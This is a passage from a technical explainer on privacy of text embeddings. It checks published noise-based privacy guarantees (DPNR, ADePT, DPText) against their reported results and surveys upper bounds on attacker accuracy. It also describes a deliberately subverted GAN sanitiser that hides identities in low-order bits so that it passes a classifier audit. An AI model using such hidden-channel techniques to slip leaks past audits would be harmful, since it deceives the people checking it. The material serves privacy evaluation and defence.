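| Distance between two embeddings | ε for that pair | Best attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 33 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 99.99997% |
| 2 | about 21,000 | indistinguishable from 100% |

Anyone who has the encoder and two candidate texts can embed both and see which is nearer to the released vector. If the embeddings are 0.1 apart, this comparison picks the wrong text about once in 3.5 million tries. Vec2Text's task of generating the text from scratch was much harder. DAEI later did much better at this with the same noise.

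To bring ε down to 10, the designer would need noise with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, a hundred times as much. In an embedding with 768 coordinates, the noise would be about 28 times as long as the embedding.

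## What does it mean when a measured result exceeds the claimed bound?

A valid limit on accuracy covers every attacker, so no attack should beat it except by luck. In the example channel, the limit for two age groups of equal size is 84.1%. With 1,000 test records, an attacker could score 86% by luck, but a score of 90% would be about five standard errors above the limit. A score that high would mean that the proof is wrong, the software doesn't do what the proof assumes, or the evaluator made a mistake in the test. Several published systems that add noise to text codes had errors in their proofs or software. One paper's own results were too good for its guarantee to be true.

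### DPNR

*Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (Lyu, He and Li, 2020) proposes a method called DPNR for almost exactly the running case. The encoder is BERT, a language model from 2018, and the server predicts a text's sentiment or topic. The phone rescales each code so that its smallest coordinate is 0 and its largest is 1, then adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every coordinate. The encoder and the server's classifier train with noise of the same scale, so they can adapt to it.

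To measure leakage, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units to guess each author's gender and age group. At ε = 0.05, the strongest setting, its average accuracy over the two attributes was:

| Texts | Always guessing the larger group | Attacker, no protection | Attacker, DPNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Trustpilot reviews | 63.6% | 65.3% | 61.6% |
| Blog posts | 53.0% | 66.1% | 50.3% |

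They call one minus the attacker's accuracy "empirical privacy". With DPNR, it was about as high as for an attacker that always makes the same guess, which seemed to confirm the guarantee.

Maheshwari and colleagues found that the guarantee was wrong because Lyu and colleagues had taken the sensitivity to be 1, the most any one coordinate can change. Laplace noise must be scaled to the largest possible L1 distance between two codes, which is the total change across all coordinates. The codes (0, 1, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, 0, …, 0) differ by 1 in every coordinate, so the sensitivity is the number of coordinates. BERT's code has 768, so a claimed ε of 0.05 is really 38.4. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper from which DPNR took the rescaling had scaled its noise to the number of values released.

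DPNR also deletes random words before encoding, and the correction removes almost all the benefit of this step. If two texts differ in one word, deleting half the words hides the difference half the time. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, this lowers ε from 1 to 0.62, but with the correct starting value of 768, it lowers ε only to 767.3.

### Task accuracy as a test of the guarantee

The server's classifier is also an attacker in the sense that matters here. It sees only the noised vector and guesses a fact about the text, so the limit on attackers applies to it too. As shown earlier, its accuracy can't exceed e^ε times the share of the most common answer. At the claimed ε of 0.05, DPNR's results compare with that limit as follows:

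| Task | Most common answer | Limit at ε = 0.05 | Reported accuracy | Smallest ε that could allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts, ten topics | 34.2% | 35.9% | 96.7% | 1.04 |
| News articles, four topics | 57.8% | 60.8% | 80.9% | 0.34 |
| Trustpilot ratings | 79.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 0.08 |

All three results exceed the limit. The blog result is 61 percentage points above it, with a margin of error of about one point on 887 test posts. For the other two tasks, the true limits are even lower than the table shows. With such a small ε, no other answer is common enough to become the better guess, so under the claimed bound the classifier could not have done better than always guessing the most common answer.

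The blog result refutes the argument for a sensitivity of 1, even though Lyu and colleagues state their guarantee only for texts that differ by a single word. Two unrelated blog posts differ by many words, so a word-by-word guarantee would allow a much larger ε between them. But the argument for a sensitivity of 1 uses only the range of the coordinates, so if it were right, it would hold for any two texts.

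Another warning sign was that accuracy on the blog topics stayed between 96.4% and 96.8% when ε fell from 5 to 0.05, even though this makes the noise a hundred times larger. Lyu and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that BERT's training had made it resistant to noise. Such resistance can't explain the result if ε is really 0.05, because the limit applies even to the best possible encoder and classifier.

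This test needs only two figures, both of which papers often report:

ε ≥ ln(accuracy / share of the most common answer)

Comparing a measured result with the claimed bound can show that a privacy guarantee is false, but not that it holds. The sentiment classifier in FEDERATE was about 75% accurate on balanced data. Under the formula for two equal groups, that accuracy requires an ε of at least ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. FEDERATE's stated ε was at least 8, so the classifier's accuracy gives no reason to doubt the guarantee.

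### Could the stated noise allow 96.7%?

An ε of 38.4 puts almost no limit on accuracy, so the correction seems to resolve the contradiction. But ε describes the noise only loosely, and we can also calculate a limit directly from the noise. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Maheshwari and colleagues do this.

At a claimed ε of 0.05, the noise has scale 20 in every coordinate, while the code's coordinates lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the phone releases one vector of 768 numbers, and take the two most distant codes, which differ by 1 everywhere. For shifts this small compared with the noise, Laplace noise of scale 20 hides about as much as Gaussian noise of standard deviation 20. The distance between the codes is √768, so

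μ ≈ √768 / 20 ≈ 1.39

and the best attacker tells the two codes apart about 75% of the time. By the Bayes security result, an attacker guessing any attribute must then be wrong at least 49% as often as the baseline guess. On the blog topics the baseline guess is wrong 65.8% of the time, so the classifier must be wrong at least 32% of the time. Its accuracy can't exceed about 68%, and the true limit is lower still because ten topics can't all have codes that differ by 1 in every coordinate.

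The reported accuracy of 96.7% is about 29 points above the limit the stated noise allows. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the limit is about 89% and the reported accuracy is 96.4%. At 0.5 and above, the noise is weak enough that the reported accuracy no longer exceeds the limit.

Something in the experiment must have differed from this description. The software may have released several vectors per text, since BERT produces one for each token and the code page for *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* sets a maximum of 128 tokens. It would take at least eight noised vectors to allow 96.7%. The test may also have used less noise than the paper states, or none. Another possible cause is the rescaling formula, which is printed without a pair of brackets and so subtracts a constant from the code without limiting its range. If the experiment used it as printed, training could have enlarged the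 codes until the noise had little effect. The missing brackets may be only a typing error, and the paper doesn't settle which explanation is right.

*CAPE* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2021), a later system, gives some idea of what such noise does to a code that really is limited to the range 0 to 1. It combined DPNR's noise with an in-training adversary and copied the sensitivity error. Its ε was 0.1, so the noise had scale 10, half the scale of DPNR's strongest noise. With noise alone, the sentiment classifier was about 74.6% accurate on British Trustpilot reviews, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.637. A classifier that gave every review the most common rating would get the same two scores, so the noise had apparently erased the sentiment. This makes DPNR's 96.7% harder to believe, although the comparison isn't direct because the two systems trained their encoders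 differently.

The same team used a sensitivity of 1 again in a larger study, *You Are What You Write* (2022), which appeared shortly before the correction. In a revised version of CAPE, Plant and colleagues acknowledge the error, adopt the normalisation that Maheshwari and colleagues proposed, and keep the old results in an appendix. The scores hardly changed: with noise alone, the gender attacker's accuracy went from 61.0% to 60.5%. In both versions, the noise left the attacker doing little better than always guessing the same gender, so no one could have told from its score that the stated ε was wrong.

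### Why the attribute attackers raised no alarm

DPNR's attackers had the same difficulty. Training the encoder to get the topic through the noise favored placing the codes for different topics as far apart as possible, but it did not similarly favor separating age groups. Suppose two age groups of equal size differ by a tenth of the permitted range in every coordinate. With noise of scale 20, the best possible attacker would guess the age group correctly 52.8% of the time, while the false guarantee allows at most 51.2%. Detecting that difference would take more than 4,000 test posts, but the blog test set had only 887.

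The attackers had even less chance of succeeding on the Trustpilot data, because an attacker reading unprotected codes beat the constant guess by only 1.7 points. On the blog posts, this positive control beat the constant guess by 13 points. But the attacker on the noised codes did worse than the constant guess, probably because it had learned accidental patterns in the training noise. Its score is equally compatible with an ε of 0.05 and an ε of 38.4.

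An attack that infers age can therefore measure reasonably well how much a system reveals about age and still be a weak test of its ε. The guarantee covers every pair of texts and every attribute, so it is easiest to refute by attacking the attribute that the encoder preserves best, which is usually the label it was trained to predict.

### The wrong norm

*ADePT* (Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, 2021) makes a different mistake about sensitivity. To rewrite a sentence privately, the system encodes it, clips the encoding to a straight-line (L2) length of at most C, adds Laplace noise of scale 2C/ε and decodes the result. The proof relies on two points in a sphere of radius C being at most 2C apart, which is true of the L2 distance, but the scale of Laplace noise must be based on the L1 distance.

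*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) gives a counterexample with two coordinates. The codes (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) both fit inside the sphere, but their L1 distance is 8C/3, which is more than the 2C the proof assumed. With n coordinates, the true sensitivity is 2C√n. Krishna and colleagues don't state n, but for typical sizes from 32 to 1,024, their ε would be about 6 to 32 times too low. When Habernal simulated random codes with 32 coordinates, almost every pair was further apart than the proof assumed. A sensitivity of 2C would have been right for Gaussian noise.

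Krishna and colleagues ran a membership inference attack, but it could hardly have exposed the error. The attack targeted a classifier trained on rewritten sentences, so the results are weak evidence of how well a rewritten sentence hides its original. They also reported the results by noise variance rather than by ε, so readers had no numerical bound to compare them with.

Correcting the sensitivity leaves another gap in the protection. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that Krishna and colleagues trained their encoder and decoder without noise on the same data they later rewrote. The decoder may have memorised some of those sentences and could reproduce them however much noise the code receives. The post-processing rule doesn't cover a decoder that has already learned from the private texts.

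### Noise that was never negative

DPText, another system for protecting text codes, generated its noise incorrectly. In *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*, Habernal (2022) suspected a problem because DPText's results on ordinary tasks looked too good for such low values of ε.

A computer usually produces Laplace noise by drawing a uniformly distributed number v and transforming it. One correct method draws v between −0.5 and 0.5 and computes

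noise = −b · sgn(v) · ln(1 − 2|v|)

where sgn(v) is the sign of v, so half the draws give negative noise. The DPText papers use this formula but draw v between 0 and 1. When v is below 0.5, the noise is positive. When v is above 0.5, the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number, and common software returns an error value. The noise is therefore never negative.

If a coordinate of the code is 1, its released value can't be below 1. An attacker who sees 0.1 therefore knows for certain that the coordinate wasn't 1. This violates differential privacy for any finite ε, although Skysong Innovations, which markets inventions from Arizona State University, describes DPText as differentially private. Habernal confirmed the formulas with the DPText team, but the source code isn't public, so we don't know what the software did with the failed draws. If it replaced them with zero, about half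 of all coordinates were released without noise.

### Habernal's check

Habernal also proposes a simple check for noise mechanisms. It runs a vector of all zeros and a vector of all ones through the mechanism ten million times each. The attacker rounds every released coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1, then guesses the input by majority vote. If the odds in favour of a correct guess exceed e^ε, the mechanism almost certainly breaks its guarantee.

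Habernal tested vectors with up to 128 coordinates. Correct Laplace noise always passed the check. A reimplementation of ADePT failed by a margin that grew with the number of coordinates, and DPText's privacy loss was infinite at every size. The check would also have shown that DPNR exceeds its claimed bound. For two opposite codes and noise of scale 20, a majority vote is correct about 75% of the time, which implies an ε of at least 1.1, while the claimed ε is 0.05.

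That figure is still far below the true 38.4, which shows why passing the check does not prove that the claimed ε holds, as Habernal acknowledges. Rounding discards how far each value lies from 0 or 1, so the attack is weaker than it could be. Even with a single coordinate, a mechanism whose true ε is 1.24 would pass as having an ε of 1. The check also tries only two inputs. Software that protected those two vectors perfectly and released all others unchanged would pass, as would software that failed once in a billion runs.

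### False alarms

Sometimes the guarantee is sound, but the measured result is compared with the wrong limit. In the corrected CAPE results, the gender attacker is 60.5% accurate at ε = 0.1, and Plant and colleagues write that it can predict gender effectively. This exceeds the 52.5% limit at that ε, but that limit applies to two equal groups, and the groups here were unequal. The attacker's F1 score was 0.754, which is what an attacker would get by always naming a group that makes up 60.5% of the data. The attacker did no better than this baseline, so it learned nothing and did not exceed the bound.

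Reused noise can produce a much larger excess. If an evaluator adds noise to each review once, stores the result and accidentally puts copies of the same record in the training and test sets, the attacker can look up the answer. A script that resets its random number generator before each review has a similar effect, because every code receives the same noise and the attacker can learn to ignore it. The evaluator should check whether the phone's software does this too, because the excess would then reflect a real privacy leak. Habernal cites a successful attack on Diffix, a commercial system for querying private databases. The attack exploited Diffix's "sticky" noise, which stays the same when someone repeats a query.

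Lyu and colleagues divided their texts at random and don't mention keeping each author's texts together, so the same people may appear in both the training and test data. That overlap could not raise DPNR's accuracy above a valid limit from local differential privacy if each test vector has fresh noise, because the attacker must still recognise the person through the noise. Repeated authors can, however, push a score above a limit calculated only for new people, such as the 59.9% for two age groups whose codes are 0.5 apart. They can also make a chance excess look like a violation if the evaluator calculates the margin of error as though every review came from a different person.

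Some published privacy figures are limits only for the inputs tested. El Zein and Henderson (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, train a network that sets how much noise to add to each text's vectors. They then measure how distinguishable the noised outputs are for pairs of texts in their data and report the largest value. A pair outside that data could be easier to distinguish, so an attack that exceeded the reported figure might only show that the data lacked such a pair.

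To find the cause of an excess, the evaluator can run the noise step alone many times on one fixed code and examine the noise it adds. A histogram of DPText's noise would have shown that none of it was negative. If the noise has the stated shape and scale and is independent across releases, as ADePT's may well have been, the next thing to check is the sensitivity used in the proof.

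## Can anything show that no attacker would do better?

A system can withstand every attacker the evaluator tries and still reveal private information to another attacker. Liu, Tan and Garg (2021) deliberately built such a system in *Subverting Privacy-Preserving GANs*. They started from a *sanitiser*, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that replaces the face in a picture with one that has the same expression but a different identity. Users can check a sanitiser by training a classifier on its output, labelled with the original identities, and measuring how often it recognises people in new sanitised pictures.

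The altered sanitiser passes this check while hiding the original identity in the new picture. It splits the picture into frequency components and changes the least significant bits of a few of them, which makes no visible difference. The expression determines which components hold the hidden bits, and the new identity determines their order. Whoever made the sanitiser can recognise the expression and the new identity in the finished picture, and use them to find and read the bits.

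| Pictures | Check on the honest sanitiser | Check on the altered sanitiser | Identities its maker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon faces, 6 characters | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Photographs, 8 people | 29% | 30% | 97% |

With 18 hidden bits, the maker could reconstruct a close likeness of the original photograph, and the check still scored 30%.

The experiment proves that a score from a finite set of attackers is not an upper limit on what other attackers can score. A sanitiser could also encrypt the identity before hiding it. An attacker who knew where to look but had no key could not then tell the encrypted bits from random ones with any practical computation, so training more networks wouldn't help. A privacy audit can't rule out a better attacker either, because it gives only a lower bound on ε.

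Liu and colleagues hid the secret deliberately, so their result is weak evidence of how often such leaks happen by accident. But it shows why the encoder shouldn't control the noise. If the phone's own software clips the code and adds the noise of the example channel, even a malicious encoder can't raise an attacker's accuracy on two equal groups above 84.1%.

### The attribute nobody tested

Even if we knew how accurately the best possible attacker could infer age, we would still know little about how accurately one could infer ethnicity or health. Some researchers have therefore hoped to train encoders that reveal only what the task needs, an idea called *least privilege*. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove that this is impossible under certain conditions.

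The size of a leak here is how much the vector improves the guess of an attacker who already knows the task label. This excludes anything the label itself gives away, since the user has to reveal the label. If the vector multiplies the server's accuracy on the task by some factor over the baseline guess, then for at least one attribute it multiplies the attacker's success by at least that factor.

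The proof starts from maximal leakage, introduced earlier. The largest factor by which a vector can improve a guess about any attribute is

Σ_z max_x P(z | x)

For each possible vector z, we take the highest probability that any review x has of producing it, then add up these probabilities over all z. If the attacker already knows the label, the maximum covers only the reviews that could have that label. The theorem assumes that every review could have received any label, so knowing the label rules out no reviews and the sum stays the same. The server's improvement in guessing sentiment can't exceed this sum either, because the server is also guessing something about the review.

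The proof also assumes a finite number of possible inputs and labels. The assumption about labels is reasonable when people disagree about them, for example about whether a face is attractive. If each review determined its label exactly, the phone could send the label alone and reveal nothing more.

The attribute that leaks may be one nobody cares about. Suppose half of all reviews are favourable, and the recorded label matches the review's real sentiment 90% of the time. The phone sends a vector containing only the real sentiment, which raises the server's accuracy at predicting the label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Suppose also that each review has an attribute that is "mismatch" when the label is wrong and otherwise a random whole number from 1 to 9. All ten values are equally likely, so someone who knows only the label guesses the attribute correctly 10% of the time. Someone who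 also has the vector can tell whether there is a mismatch and guesses correctly 20% of the time, a factor of 2. This violates least privilege, even though learning the attribute harms no one.

The theorem therefore doesn't prove that age or ethnicity must leak, but the experiments are more worrying. Stadler and colleagues trained networks on face photographs to predict each of 12 attributes in turn, then trained attackers to infer the other attributes from the codes. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the network's gain on the task. For example, the codes from a network trained to detect smiles helped the attacker guess whether the person was white.

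They then trained each encoder to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but another leaked more, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. The theorem predicts that some attribute will still leak, but not that hiding one will make another leak more. An evaluator who tested only the hidden attribute would have reported an improvement.

Local differential privacy covers every attribute, including contrived ones, but it limits the server's accuracy just as it limits an attacker's. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) cites an earlier proof that an encoding can't be useful and also make every pair of inputs hard to tell apart. Researchers have therefore looked for upper limits on an attacker's success that cover one attribute, one population or one kind of attack.

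### Comparing the densities of two groups

For two equally common groups, the Bayes-optimal attacker's accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the *statistical distance* between the groups' vector distributions. This is the largest difference, over all sets of vectors, between the two groups' probabilities of producing a vector in the set. Calculating Δ requires the density of the vectors in each group, which is hard to work out because an ordinary encoder can send many inputs to the same code.

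Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, use encoders that they can run backwards. If p is the density of the inputs and f the encoder, the density of a code z is

p(f⁻¹(z)) · |det ∂f⁻¹/∂z|

where the determinant accounts for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the space around z. They train a separate encoder for each group so that the two sets of codes overlap as much as possible. On census data, they compared the result with three adversarially trained encoders:

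| Method | Attackers of the kind used in training | Other attackers | Limit for any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Fair normalizing flows | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

The new method's accuracy on the intended task was 84.4%, about 1.5 points below the others.

The limit would be proven if the input densities were known and Δ were calculated exactly. Balunović and colleagues instead estimate Δ from samples, and by their formula, about 22,000 samples from each group give the accuracy limit to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But they also had to estimate the input densities, so for real people the 61.1% is only an estimate. If each density were wrong by a statistical distance of 0.05, the limit would have to rise to 66.1%, and usually nobody can calculate the actual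 error. The attackers they trained stayed below the limit, but the certificate was meant to replace this kind of evidence.

The method also has practical drawbacks for the running case. The phone would need the reviewer's age group to choose the encoder, and the density of text is much harder to estimate than that of a small table.

A similar calculation is possible with an ordinary encoder because the noise distribution is known. Suppose the evaluator has the codes of 500 randomly chosen reviewers from each age group, and an attacker who has this list, with ages, receives a noised vector from a random person on it. The attacker's best rule is to compute the noise density around each code at the received vector, average these densities within each group, and pick the group with the higher average. The evaluator can calculate this rule's accuracy by simulation, as precisely as necessary.

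On average, the result is at least as high as the best attacker's accuracy on the whole population, because chance differences between the two samples also help to separate them. In the example channel, replacing one reviewer can change the result only slightly, so adding 2.6 percentage points gives an upper limit that holds with 95% confidence. If each group's sampled codes were all at one point, and the two points were 0.5 apart, the limit would be 62.5%, close to the true maximum of 59.9%. But when the noise is small compared with the distances between codes, each vector reveals which person on the list it came from, so the calculated accuracy approaches 100%, whatever the population's true figure.

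Neural estimates of mutual information don't provide such a limit, for the reasons given earlier. Zhang and colleagues prove that accuracy on a two-valued attribute is at most 1 − H/(2 log₂(6/H)), where H is the remaining uncertainty about the attribute in bits. But H has to be estimated too, and even when a vector reveals nothing about which of two equal groups someone belongs to (H = 1), the bound on accuracy is still 80.7%.

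### Estimating the best error from nearest neighbours

Cherubin and colleagues' F-BLEAU estimates the Bayes-optimal attacker's error with nearest-neighbour rules. For any distribution, such a rule's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of labelled vectors grows, provided the number of neighbours consulted also grows, but more slowly.

Even a rule that consults only one neighbour is informative. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is practically identical to the target vector. If a share p of the people with that vector are under 35, the target and the neighbour belong to different groups with probability 2p(1 − p), while the best attacker is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Averaging over all vectors gives

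best possible error ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2E))/2

where E is the error of the one-neighbour rule. In the first toy system E is 36.5%, so the best attacker's error is at least 24% and its accuracy at most 76%. The true maximum is 74%.

With limited data, the formula can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, age depends on whether an odd or even number of the twenty coordinates are negative, and there are about a million combinations of signs. With 10,000 labelled vectors, the nearest neighbour would usually have a different combination, and E would be close to 50%. The formula would then imply that no attacker can do much better than chance, although the best attacker is right about 70% of the time.

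A confidence interval around E doesn't rule out a better attacker, because it accounts only for chance variation in the test sample. The result is therefore an estimate guaranteed to be right only with unlimited data. A low E is more conclusive, because it comes from a successful attack.

### Limiting how closely an attacker can reconstruct the input

*Fisher information* measures how much the distribution of released vectors changes when the input changes slightly. For an encoder with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is the matrix

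I(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x) / σ²

where J(x) holds the rates at which the code's coordinates change with the input's. An established bound puts an attacker's average squared error per coordinate at no less than d/trace(I), where d is the number of input coordinates.

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, point out that this bound covers only unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions of any given input are right on average. Real attackers use what they know about typical inputs. In the earlier denoising example, with a clean variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the bound is 1, but an attacker who multiplied the noised value by 0.8 had an error of only 0.8. Maeng and colleagues derive a bound for every attacker by adding a matrix S, which represents knowledge of the input distribution:

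average squared error ≥ d / (E[trace I(x)] + trace S)

In the example S is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which the attacker reaches exactly.

In August 2026, Hwang and colleagues showed that this bound can be far too loose when an encoder keeps some directions and discards others. Their replacement is

average squared error ≥ (1/d) · trace((E[I(x)] + S)⁻¹)

Suppose an input has two independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, and the Fisher information is 99 for the first and zero for the second. The older bound is about 0.02. The new bound is 0.505, which is correct because the attacker learns nothing about the second coordinate. If the encoder adds no noise, the older bound falls to zero, while an extension of the new one gives 0.5. The new bounds held against the attacks that Hwang and colleagues tried on handwritten digits and small photographs.

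But if the sign of the first coordinate gave the reviewer's age group, an attacker could guess the age group correctly about 97% of the time even though the reconstruction error stayed above 0.505.

These bounds are proven when the input distribution is known and smooth. Text is made of separate words, so it doesn't meet the smoothness condition at all. Photographs don't have a smooth distribution either, so both teams add a little noise to them first. The teams also have to estimate S for real photographs with a neural network. If that estimate understates what an attacker knows about typical photographs, the bound is wrong, so in practice the bound is an estimate.

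### Setting the noise by simulation

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, let the designer choose what counts as a successful attack and then limit how often any attacker can succeed. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.) The attacker knows the distribution of the secret data and how the system works. If the best success rate is p without the release and q with it, then

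q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ I(X; Z)

with mutual information in nats. As *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains, a designer needs only the prior success rate and a cap on mutual information to get a limit for any attack. If the secret has 100 equally likely values, a cap of 1 nat keeps the success rate below about 36%. The same cap rules out nothing for two equally likely values.

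To enforce the cap, the designer runs the system on many random inputs, measures how much its output varies in each direction, and then adds Gaussian noise, with more in directions where the output varies more. The cap comes from the channel capacity formula, with the measured variation in place of a maximum length. The measurements may be slightly off, so Xiao and Devadas add a safety margin and prove that the cap holds with a confidence the designer chooses. The proof assumes that the random inputs come from the same population as the real ones.

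The method can need much less noise than a worst-case guarantee. Xiao and Devadas considered publishing the average of a random half of 60,000 photographs while revealing at most 1 nat about which ones were included. This required noise with a typical length of 0.28, compared with 17.7 under a worst-case analysis. For a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the method's noise lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

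The reduction in noise can leave unusual people exposed. Suppose ordinary codes vary along one direction with a standard deviation of 0.25, and one reviewer in 10,000 writes in a dialect that moves the code by 1 in another direction, which no one else's reviews use. With average leakage capped at half a nat, and ignoring the safety margin, the method adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05 in the dialect's direction. A dialect speaker's vector would then be about 20 noise standard deviations from everyone else's, even though average leakage stayed within the cap.

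For most other reviewers, the method may add more noise than necessary. Zhang and Vorobeychik's *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (2025) proves that the formula is exact only when the noised output is normally distributed. If two equally large age groups each sit at a single point, with the points 2 apart and noise of standard deviation 0.25, the formula gives 2.04 bits, although the age group contains only one bit. The paper proposes choosing the noise through a game between the designer and a simulated attacker, which in its ideal form leaks exactly as much as the cap allows. But if a trained network played the attacker and missed part of the leak, the designer would add too little noise.

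Hwang and colleagues observe that no one has tested PAC privacy's limits for encodings against realistic attacks. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) warns that adding up the caps for separate answers can understate the total leakage when an attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. The designer set the noise for the whole population, but an answer that hardly varies across that population may vary a lot among the few people who remain as candidates. The paper adjusts the noise to the history of questions and answers so that the caps add up correctly. The eavesdropper in the running case can't choose what the phone sends, so if the phone sends the same review several times with fresh noise, the designer can add the caps without this adjustment.
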